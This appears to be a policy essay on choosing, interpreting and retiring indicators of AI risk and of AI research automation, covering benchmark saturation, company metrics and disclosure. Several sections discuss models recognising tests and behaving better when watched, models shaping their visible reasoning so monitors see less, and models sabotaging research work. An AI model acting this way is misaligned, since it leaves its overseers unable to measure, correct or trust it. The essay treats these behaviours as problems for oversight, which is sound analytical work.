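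The jet's airline could not see the data on how close aircraft were coming to each other, so it had little chance of noticing the pattern. The NTSB wants the FAA to define "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of where these encounters happen. These steps might not have prevented the crash, since the Army did not routinely use even the data the FAA already published. But another helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners.

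Publishing the radar data would not have discouraged pilots from reporting mistakes, because radar tracks an aircraft whether or not its pilot trusts the FAA. Scores from tests that CAISI runs itself are more like radar data than like a pilot's account of a mistake. The main difference is that CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to hand it over.

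## Which indicators to report, and when to change them

A safety board can count close encounters between aircraft for decades and compare the years, because 400 feet apart is as close today as it was in 2013. A score of 65 percent on an AI test goes out of date much faster. Developers build stronger models, learn what the test rewards and reorganise their own work, so within a year or two the same score may be poor evidence about risk. Somebody then has to decide what to measure instead, and a bad choice can mislead the public and officials.

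### When scores reach the ceiling

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and one model answers 97 correctly and another 98. The second model may not be better, because a different set of 100 questions would have produced slightly different scores. Statisticians estimate this variation with the standard error, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. It is about 1.7 percentage points for a score of 97 and 1.4 for a score of 98. The standard error of the gap between them is √(1.7² + 1.4²), or about 2.2 points. Researchers usually want a gap about twice its standard error before they call one model better, so luck could easily explain a gap of one point. The test would need about 1,900 questions for a one-point gap to meet that standard.

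*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to measure saturation, which is the loss of a benchmark's ability to separate the best models. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio, *R*. The saturation index, *e*<sup>−*R*²</sup>, approaches 1 as the gap disappears. If the scores of 98 and 97 belonged to the best and fifth-best models, *R* would be 0.45 and the index would be 0.81.

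Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher. Larger tests held up better. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

The index depends on a judgement about how much a test's size should count. By default, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. This raises the index in the example from 0.81 to 0.98. When they changed that setting, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking hardly changed. The index is therefore useful for deciding which benchmarks to examine first, but is a poor automatic trigger for retiring one.

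Models can also reach a benchmark's ceiling much sooner than expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd says he predicted that models would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Only six points remain, so the benchmark can no longer measure a large improvement.

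Both Astra models succeeded in every attempt they completed on UK AISI's Zero Energy test, so the success rate was already at its maximum when the results came out. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 78 percent, so the two models could differ quite a lot. The institute can still compare how long each run took and what it cost. If the median cost of a successful break-in fell from $168 to $17, far more people could afford one, even though the success rate stayed at 100 percent.

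METR's time horizon also avoids a fixed maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR timed hired programmers on its tasks, some of which took about eight hours. On this scale, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about two seconds and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours, 5,400 times as long. A percentage score could not have covered that range. But METR still has to find tasks long enough to challenge each new model, and the blog version of *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that models can quickly saturate even these.

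Whether a saturated test is still useful depends on the decision it informs. If Heron's developer restricts any model that scores above 60 percent, it doesn't need to know whether the next one scores 97 or 98. In tests of safeguards, however, small gaps near the ceiling can matter a great deal. A model that refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests complies twice as often as one that refuses 99.5 percent, and testers would need about 2,300 requests to detect that difference reliably.

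### When developers or models adapt to the test

A developer can train a model towards a test without seeing the test's questions. Suppose Heron's developer trains Heron's successor on thousands of practice networks that resemble the simulated office in its cyber test. The successor might then score 90 percent on the test but only 50 percent on a factory's network, which has different equipment. The 90 percent score correctly measures a narrower skill than the developer meant to track. A small set of tasks with a different design, written after training has finished, would reveal the gap.

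The model itself can also adapt. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Behavioural tests may therefore underestimate how badly a model acts in real use.

Suppose a model sabotages 4 percent of its real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 75 percent of tests, the testers will measure a sabotage rate of 1 percent. If its successor sabotages real tasks at the same rate but recognises 95 percent of tests, they will measure 0.2 percent, and a chart of the two results will show a fivefold improvement. To interpret the chart, readers would need to know how often each model recognised tests, which is difficult to measure if a model can recognise a test without revealing it in its output.

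Testers have often looked for such thoughts in a model's visible reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this evidence is becoming less informative. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling their visible reasoning when asked. A falling count of suspicious passages could therefore mean that models have become safer or that they write down less of their reasoning.

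Anyone can spot saturation from a row of scores near 100. Test awareness is more dangerous because it makes the results look like good news.

### When the risk moves elsewhere

An indicator can remain accurate while the activity it was meant to track moves somewhere it doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains an example, although OpenAI uses it for another purpose. On 7 August 2026, the company tightened security around its Astra models because of early evidence about their cyber abilities. The following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models for one kind of training work fell by 59.2 percent. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

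The total amount of this work had hardly changed, but anyone who tracked only Astra would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. OpenAI had good reason to treat Astra differently, and nothing suggests it was trying to mislead anyone. But a rule that limited only a company's most capable model could produce a similar shift, so regulators would need to track the total as well.

### Measuring what happens inside companies

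In addition to benchmark scores, several groups now want companies to report how they use AI in their own research. Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, but not whether a company has delegated research work to it or whether anyone checks the results.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sets out indicators from a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It arranges the tasks of AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Benchmarks exist for the lower two rungs, but the workshop's organisers knew of none for the upper two. Companies could easily look transparent by publishing many coding scores and nothing about who chooses the experiments. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly models move up the ladder, because evidence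 about the top rung may appear only shortly before full automation.

Benchmarks can give early warning, since a model must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it. Figures from inside companies reflect real use but tend to arrive late. For example, a company might stop relying on its junior engineers months before it changes whom it hires.

IFP builds on the CSET findings and asks for five categories of information:

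- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much performance improves with more training
- capabilities that AI research requires, from writing code to managing a team
- each company's own use of AI in research, including staffing and computing power
- how the company manages the risks, and any incidents
- the documents that describe how its models should behave

Each category has a different weakness. A company can choose favourable benchmarks for the first two, define its categories of work to suit itself in the third, describe a procedure that staff ignore in the fourth, and publish admirable principles in the fifth without training its models to follow them closely.

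The GovAI report covers measurement in the most detail. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and give the limitations of each. The table lists seven, with their judgement of how sensitive the information is.

| Metric | How a company would measure it | How the figure could mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | One huge training run raises it; moving costs to another budget changes it | Moderate |
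| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments, AI agents that staff use, and customers | Companies may sort the same work differently | High |
| Researchers' time | Software sorts on-screen activity into coding, reviewing AI output and so on | An hour of skimming counts the same as an hour of careful review | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Staff estimate how much AI speeds up each task | Staff may guess badly or give the answer managers want | Low |
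| Defects in AI work | Share of outputs that turn out to be faulty, by level of review | Careless checking produces a low figure | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Better monitoring raises the count; a narrow definition lowers it | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI agents may take without human approval | Staff may approve requests without reading them | Moderate to high |

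The capital share is the easiest indicator to calculate but one of the harder ones to interpret. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on research staff, its capital share is 75 percent. If it then spends another $3 billion on a single training run, the share rises to 86 percent, even though its researchers may have delegated no additional work to AI.

Some metrics can only be interpreted in pairs. Suppose a company's models make 100 attempts at subversion one year and its monitors catch 20 percent of them. The next year the models make 60 attempts and better monitors catch 50 percent. The reported count rises from 20 to 30 even though actual attempts fall by 40 percent, so a company that published only the count would seem to be doing worse when it had improved. Chan and colleagues also propose staged tests, in which the company instructs a model to sabotage its work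 and records how often the monitors notice. Dividing the count by that detection rate gives the actual number of attempts in this example, provided that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which they may not be.

The gap between internal and released models appears on both the CSET and IFP lists and is one of the more useful indicators for people outside the company. Reporting it requires two measurements: how many months the company has used its best model internally, and how far that model outscores the best public one on the same tests. If the internal model scores 80 percent on Heron's cyber test and the public one scores 65 percent, the score gap is 15 percentage points.

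A company could shrink the reported gap between its internal and public models by calling its newest system unfinished, or by counting a release to three selected customers as public. A saturated test can also hide the gap, since two very different models may both score 98. The definition of an internal model therefore has to cover any model that staff use for real work, and the tests have to be hard enough to show the difference between the internal and public models.

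### Problems with the first published figures

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures of this kind in 2026, and readers could easily misinterpret them. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three. If a faster model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall even though the company had become more automated.

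OpenAI also reported that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If that share falls next year, agents may have become more reliable, or busy researchers may have stopped checking the agents' work. The company calls its measurements preliminary and says that figures such as the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

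Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* drew on similar internal data. The company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but The Decoder pointed out that the real productivity gain was unclear. People still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the bottleneck. If coding took half of a project's time and became eight times as fast, with no other changes, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

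The same arithmetic makes small changes important near full automation. If AI does 90 percent of research work almost instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, research goes ten times as fast. At 99 percent, it goes a hundred times as fast. The indicator would have risen by only nine percentage points, which a reader used to larger jumps might not notice.

Staff surveys are also hard to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers, and even people who accept the answers disagree about what they imply. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up of staff's work would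 be enough. A fourfold gain is therefore about a tenth of the way to this warning sign by Anthropic's estimate, but nearly there by Redwood Research's. Companies should publish how they convert productivity gains into overall progress along with the survey result.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits, and objects that none of the figures measures whether staff understand the work. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development, using a scale from Epoch AI, which has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. A person supervises and approves the work Claude leads, but can approve it without understanding it.

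In one fictional example, a team uses AI agents to write most of a program that runs experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. People have reviewed every change, the automatic checks have passed, and the team's leader describes the design well. An auditor then asks what happens when an experiment stops early. The leader says the program leaves that experiment out. In fact, unknown to anyone on the team, the program fills in the missing scores with typical values, so the model from a failed experiment could be chosen as the best.

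Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question staff in this way about selected pieces of work, without AI help, and to stop development of any piece that nobody can explain. Such audits would be slow, and companies have not shown that the audits work at scale. But they would be harder to game than a count of reviews, because staff who prepare by studying their own code are doing what the auditors want.

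### Conflicting signals from Anthropic and Epoch AI

IFP reports conflicting evidence on whether AI progress had sped up. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its recent Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Anthropic's measurements and an independent index could differ and both be right. Anthropic can measure its own models before outsiders get access to them, so a jump may appear later in the index. The two sources may also weight coding, mathematics and other skills differently, and averaging many skills could hide a steep rise in one. If an index includes saturated tests, it might not show an acceleration among the strongest models.

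A finding of "no speed-up" can also be less reassuring than it sounds, depending on the baseline. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress on its capabilities index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, so a flat growth rate in 2026 could mean that progress was continuing at that faster pace.

Anthropic has mixed incentives. A steep trend impresses investors and supports the company's warnings about risk, but it might also lead a regulator to impose restrictions. Epoch AI has less reason to favour any one developer but sees less of what happens inside each. Its independent index is therefore better for comparing companies, while Anthropic's data may give earlier warning. A reader with only one of them would have drawn too confident a conclusion, and an official who received Anthropic's figures privately would still have needed the public index to put them in context.

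Governments also need to decide in advance what they will do the next time indicators conflict. Waiting for every indicator to agree would let the slowest one delay any action, but if a single alarm is enough, one faulty test could halt a company's work. A reasonable compromise is to start a closer investigation within a few weeks of one alarming indicator, and to require stronger evidence before restricting a model.

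### Choosing a replacement

People tend to replace a worn-out test with a harder version of the same thing, which may no longer be what most needs watching. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for choosing early warning signs, named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts from different fields which milestones would probably come before a major event.
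2. Have them draw a diagram with an arrow from each milestone to the others that it makes possible.
3. Watch the milestones that have the most arrows leading out of them.

Suppose the event is that a company can no longer tell what its AI research agents are doing. Experts might list the milestones "agents write most of the code", "agents choose which experiments to run", "agents maintain the monitoring software" and "agents work for a week without supervision". If they decided that agents' control of the monitoring software made most of the later failures possible, that would be the milestone to watch, even though the share of code written by agents is far easier to measure.

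Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype. If the experts shared the same wrong picture of AI, their diagram would be wrong. The method's main advantage is that it makes people write down why an indicator matters, so when the indicator stops being useful, others can see which arrow in the diagram they still need to watch. A milestone also can't serve as an indicator after it happens, so any list of milestones needs regular revision.

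### Rules for retiring an indicator

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's creators decide in advance when to revise or retire it. The same approach would suit indicators from inside companies, though each way an indicator can become less useful needs different evidence and a different response.

| Problem | Evidence that it has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The best models score about the same in two successive rounds, and the test cannot measure the next threshold | Add harder tasks, or switch to cost or time |
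| Training towards the test | Models score much better on the test than on new tasks of a different design | Replace the tasks and keep the aim |
| Test awareness | Models behave worse in real use, or in tests they do not recognise | Stop relying on the result alone; add monitoring of real work |
| Risk has moved | Incidents keep happening in areas that the indicator does not cover | Widen the indicator to cover the total |

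The next step is to run both the old and new indicators on the same models. Otherwise, changing the test can loosen a safety rule by accident. In this example, Heron's developer replaces its 40 cyber tasks with 200 harder ones and runs both tests on three models.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's predecessor | 35% | 5% |
| Heron | 65% | 20% |
| Heron's successor | 95% | 55% |

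If the company keeps its 60 percent limit for the new test, the successor will go unrestricted with a score of 55 percent, although it is much better at breaking into networks than Heron, which reached the limit on the old test. Interpolating between the first two rows gives a new limit of about 17 or 18 percent. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 old tasks and three models, so a cautious company might set the limit at 15 percent.

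When a new test replaces an old one, the period in which both are run has to include older models, because the newest ones may all be at the old test's ceiling. This overlap might last for three major releases or six months, whichever is longer. It takes some staff time and computing power, but without it nobody can tell whether the figures changed because of the models or because of the test. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had this problem in 2025.

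The company or agency should then publish its reasons, the final results on the old indicator, the comparison with the new one, and the names of the people who approved the change. OpenAI published its reasons when it stopped reporting scores on its 500-problem programming test.

Published reasons are not enough to stop a company from dropping an indicator because it looks bad. Suppose its count of subversion incidents doubles, and its managers decide that the definition was always too broad. They may sincerely believe this, and they may even be right. Three further rules would help:

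- The company has to set its retirement criteria before it sees the next result.
- If an indicator has worsened in its last two readings, an outside reviewer must agree before the company can drop it.
- Any model that has crossed a threshold stays above it until the new test gives good reason to think otherwise.

The third rule is the most important. A cyber test on which every model scores 98 percent can no longer distinguish between models, but the models are still dangerous.

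Sometimes an indicator has no ready replacement. UK AISI's December report warns that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring a model's visible reasoning. Abandoning this monitoring just because it has become less reliable would be a mistake. A company could keep using it, publish how often it misses misbehaviour in staged tests, and treat a clean result as weak evidence.

### How the audience may change

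The right audience for an indicator can change as models improve. When an early model completes 5 percent of Heron's tasks, its developer can publish example transcripts with little risk. At 65 percent the transcripts contain working attacks, so the developer should publish only the score and the test conditions. The people such a model could harm also have more reason to want the score than they did at 5 percent, so the developer should announce it more prominently as the danger grows.

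Indicators of AI R&D automation are different because they contain few instructions a criminal could use. The main reasons to restrict them are to protect commercial secrets and to avoid helping rivals automate faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals. They name capital share, computing power, subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as good candidates. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier option in which government gets the sensitive detail and the public gets a more general report.

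Aggregate industry figures work poorly with so few companies. If four developers each record 2 subversion incidents and a fifth records 42, the average is 10, which is far from every developer's count and hides the one that needs attention. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would be more useful. People might guess the company, but they would at least know that a serious problem existed.

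A company may be tempted to hide bad results by moving an indicator from public to confidential reporting, just as it may be tempted to drop the indicator. It could claim that its figures are commercially sensitive in the quarter when they get worse. To prevent this, it could decide beforehand which results would make an indicator confidential. It could also maintain a public notice of who still receives the indicator and whether it has crossed a threshold.

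### Whether government should choose alone

Government has some advantages in choosing replacement indicators. It can compare confidential figures from several companies, use classified knowledge and, if a law allows it, demand data that companies would not volunteer. A company that picks its own indicators will prefer ones on which it does well.

Officials have interests too, and may prefer a measure that shows their country ahead or avoid one that would oblige them to restrict a popular product. The White House could presumably retire a classified test as quietly as it halted CAISI's reports. Small teams may also keep an indicator that is no longer useful because nobody has time to build a new one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which is a good reason not to leave the choice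 of indicators to one office.

Reporting indicator changes only to government therefore seems a poor choice, even for secret tests. A public register could record that version 3 of a cyber test replaced version 2 on a given date because the best models had reached version 2's ceiling. It could also record that testers ran both versions on four models and that an independent assessor judged the new threshold no looser than the old one, all without revealing a task or a score. For unclassified indicators, outsiders could propose replacements and keep running the old test if they disagreed with its retirement.

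IFP suggests that CAISI write guidelines on thresholds for automated AI research with public input from American and foreign companies and outside testers. Cremer and Whittlestone would also involve the people AI affects. Most citizens could not judge whether a 200-task cyber test is better than a 40-task one, but they could reasonably decide that they care more about attacks on hospitals than on banks, and experts would then build a different test.

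The law also has to allow the measures to change. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure requirements could lock in outdated measures and make companies more guarded in informal conversations with officials. A statute that required "the score on FrontierMath" would have become nearly useless within months. The law could instead require companies to report the measures on a list that an expert body revises every year, and could set the requirements for overlap, published reasons and outside review in the statute itself. Companies and officials could then improve the measures, but they would have to explain publicly why they had stopped using one.
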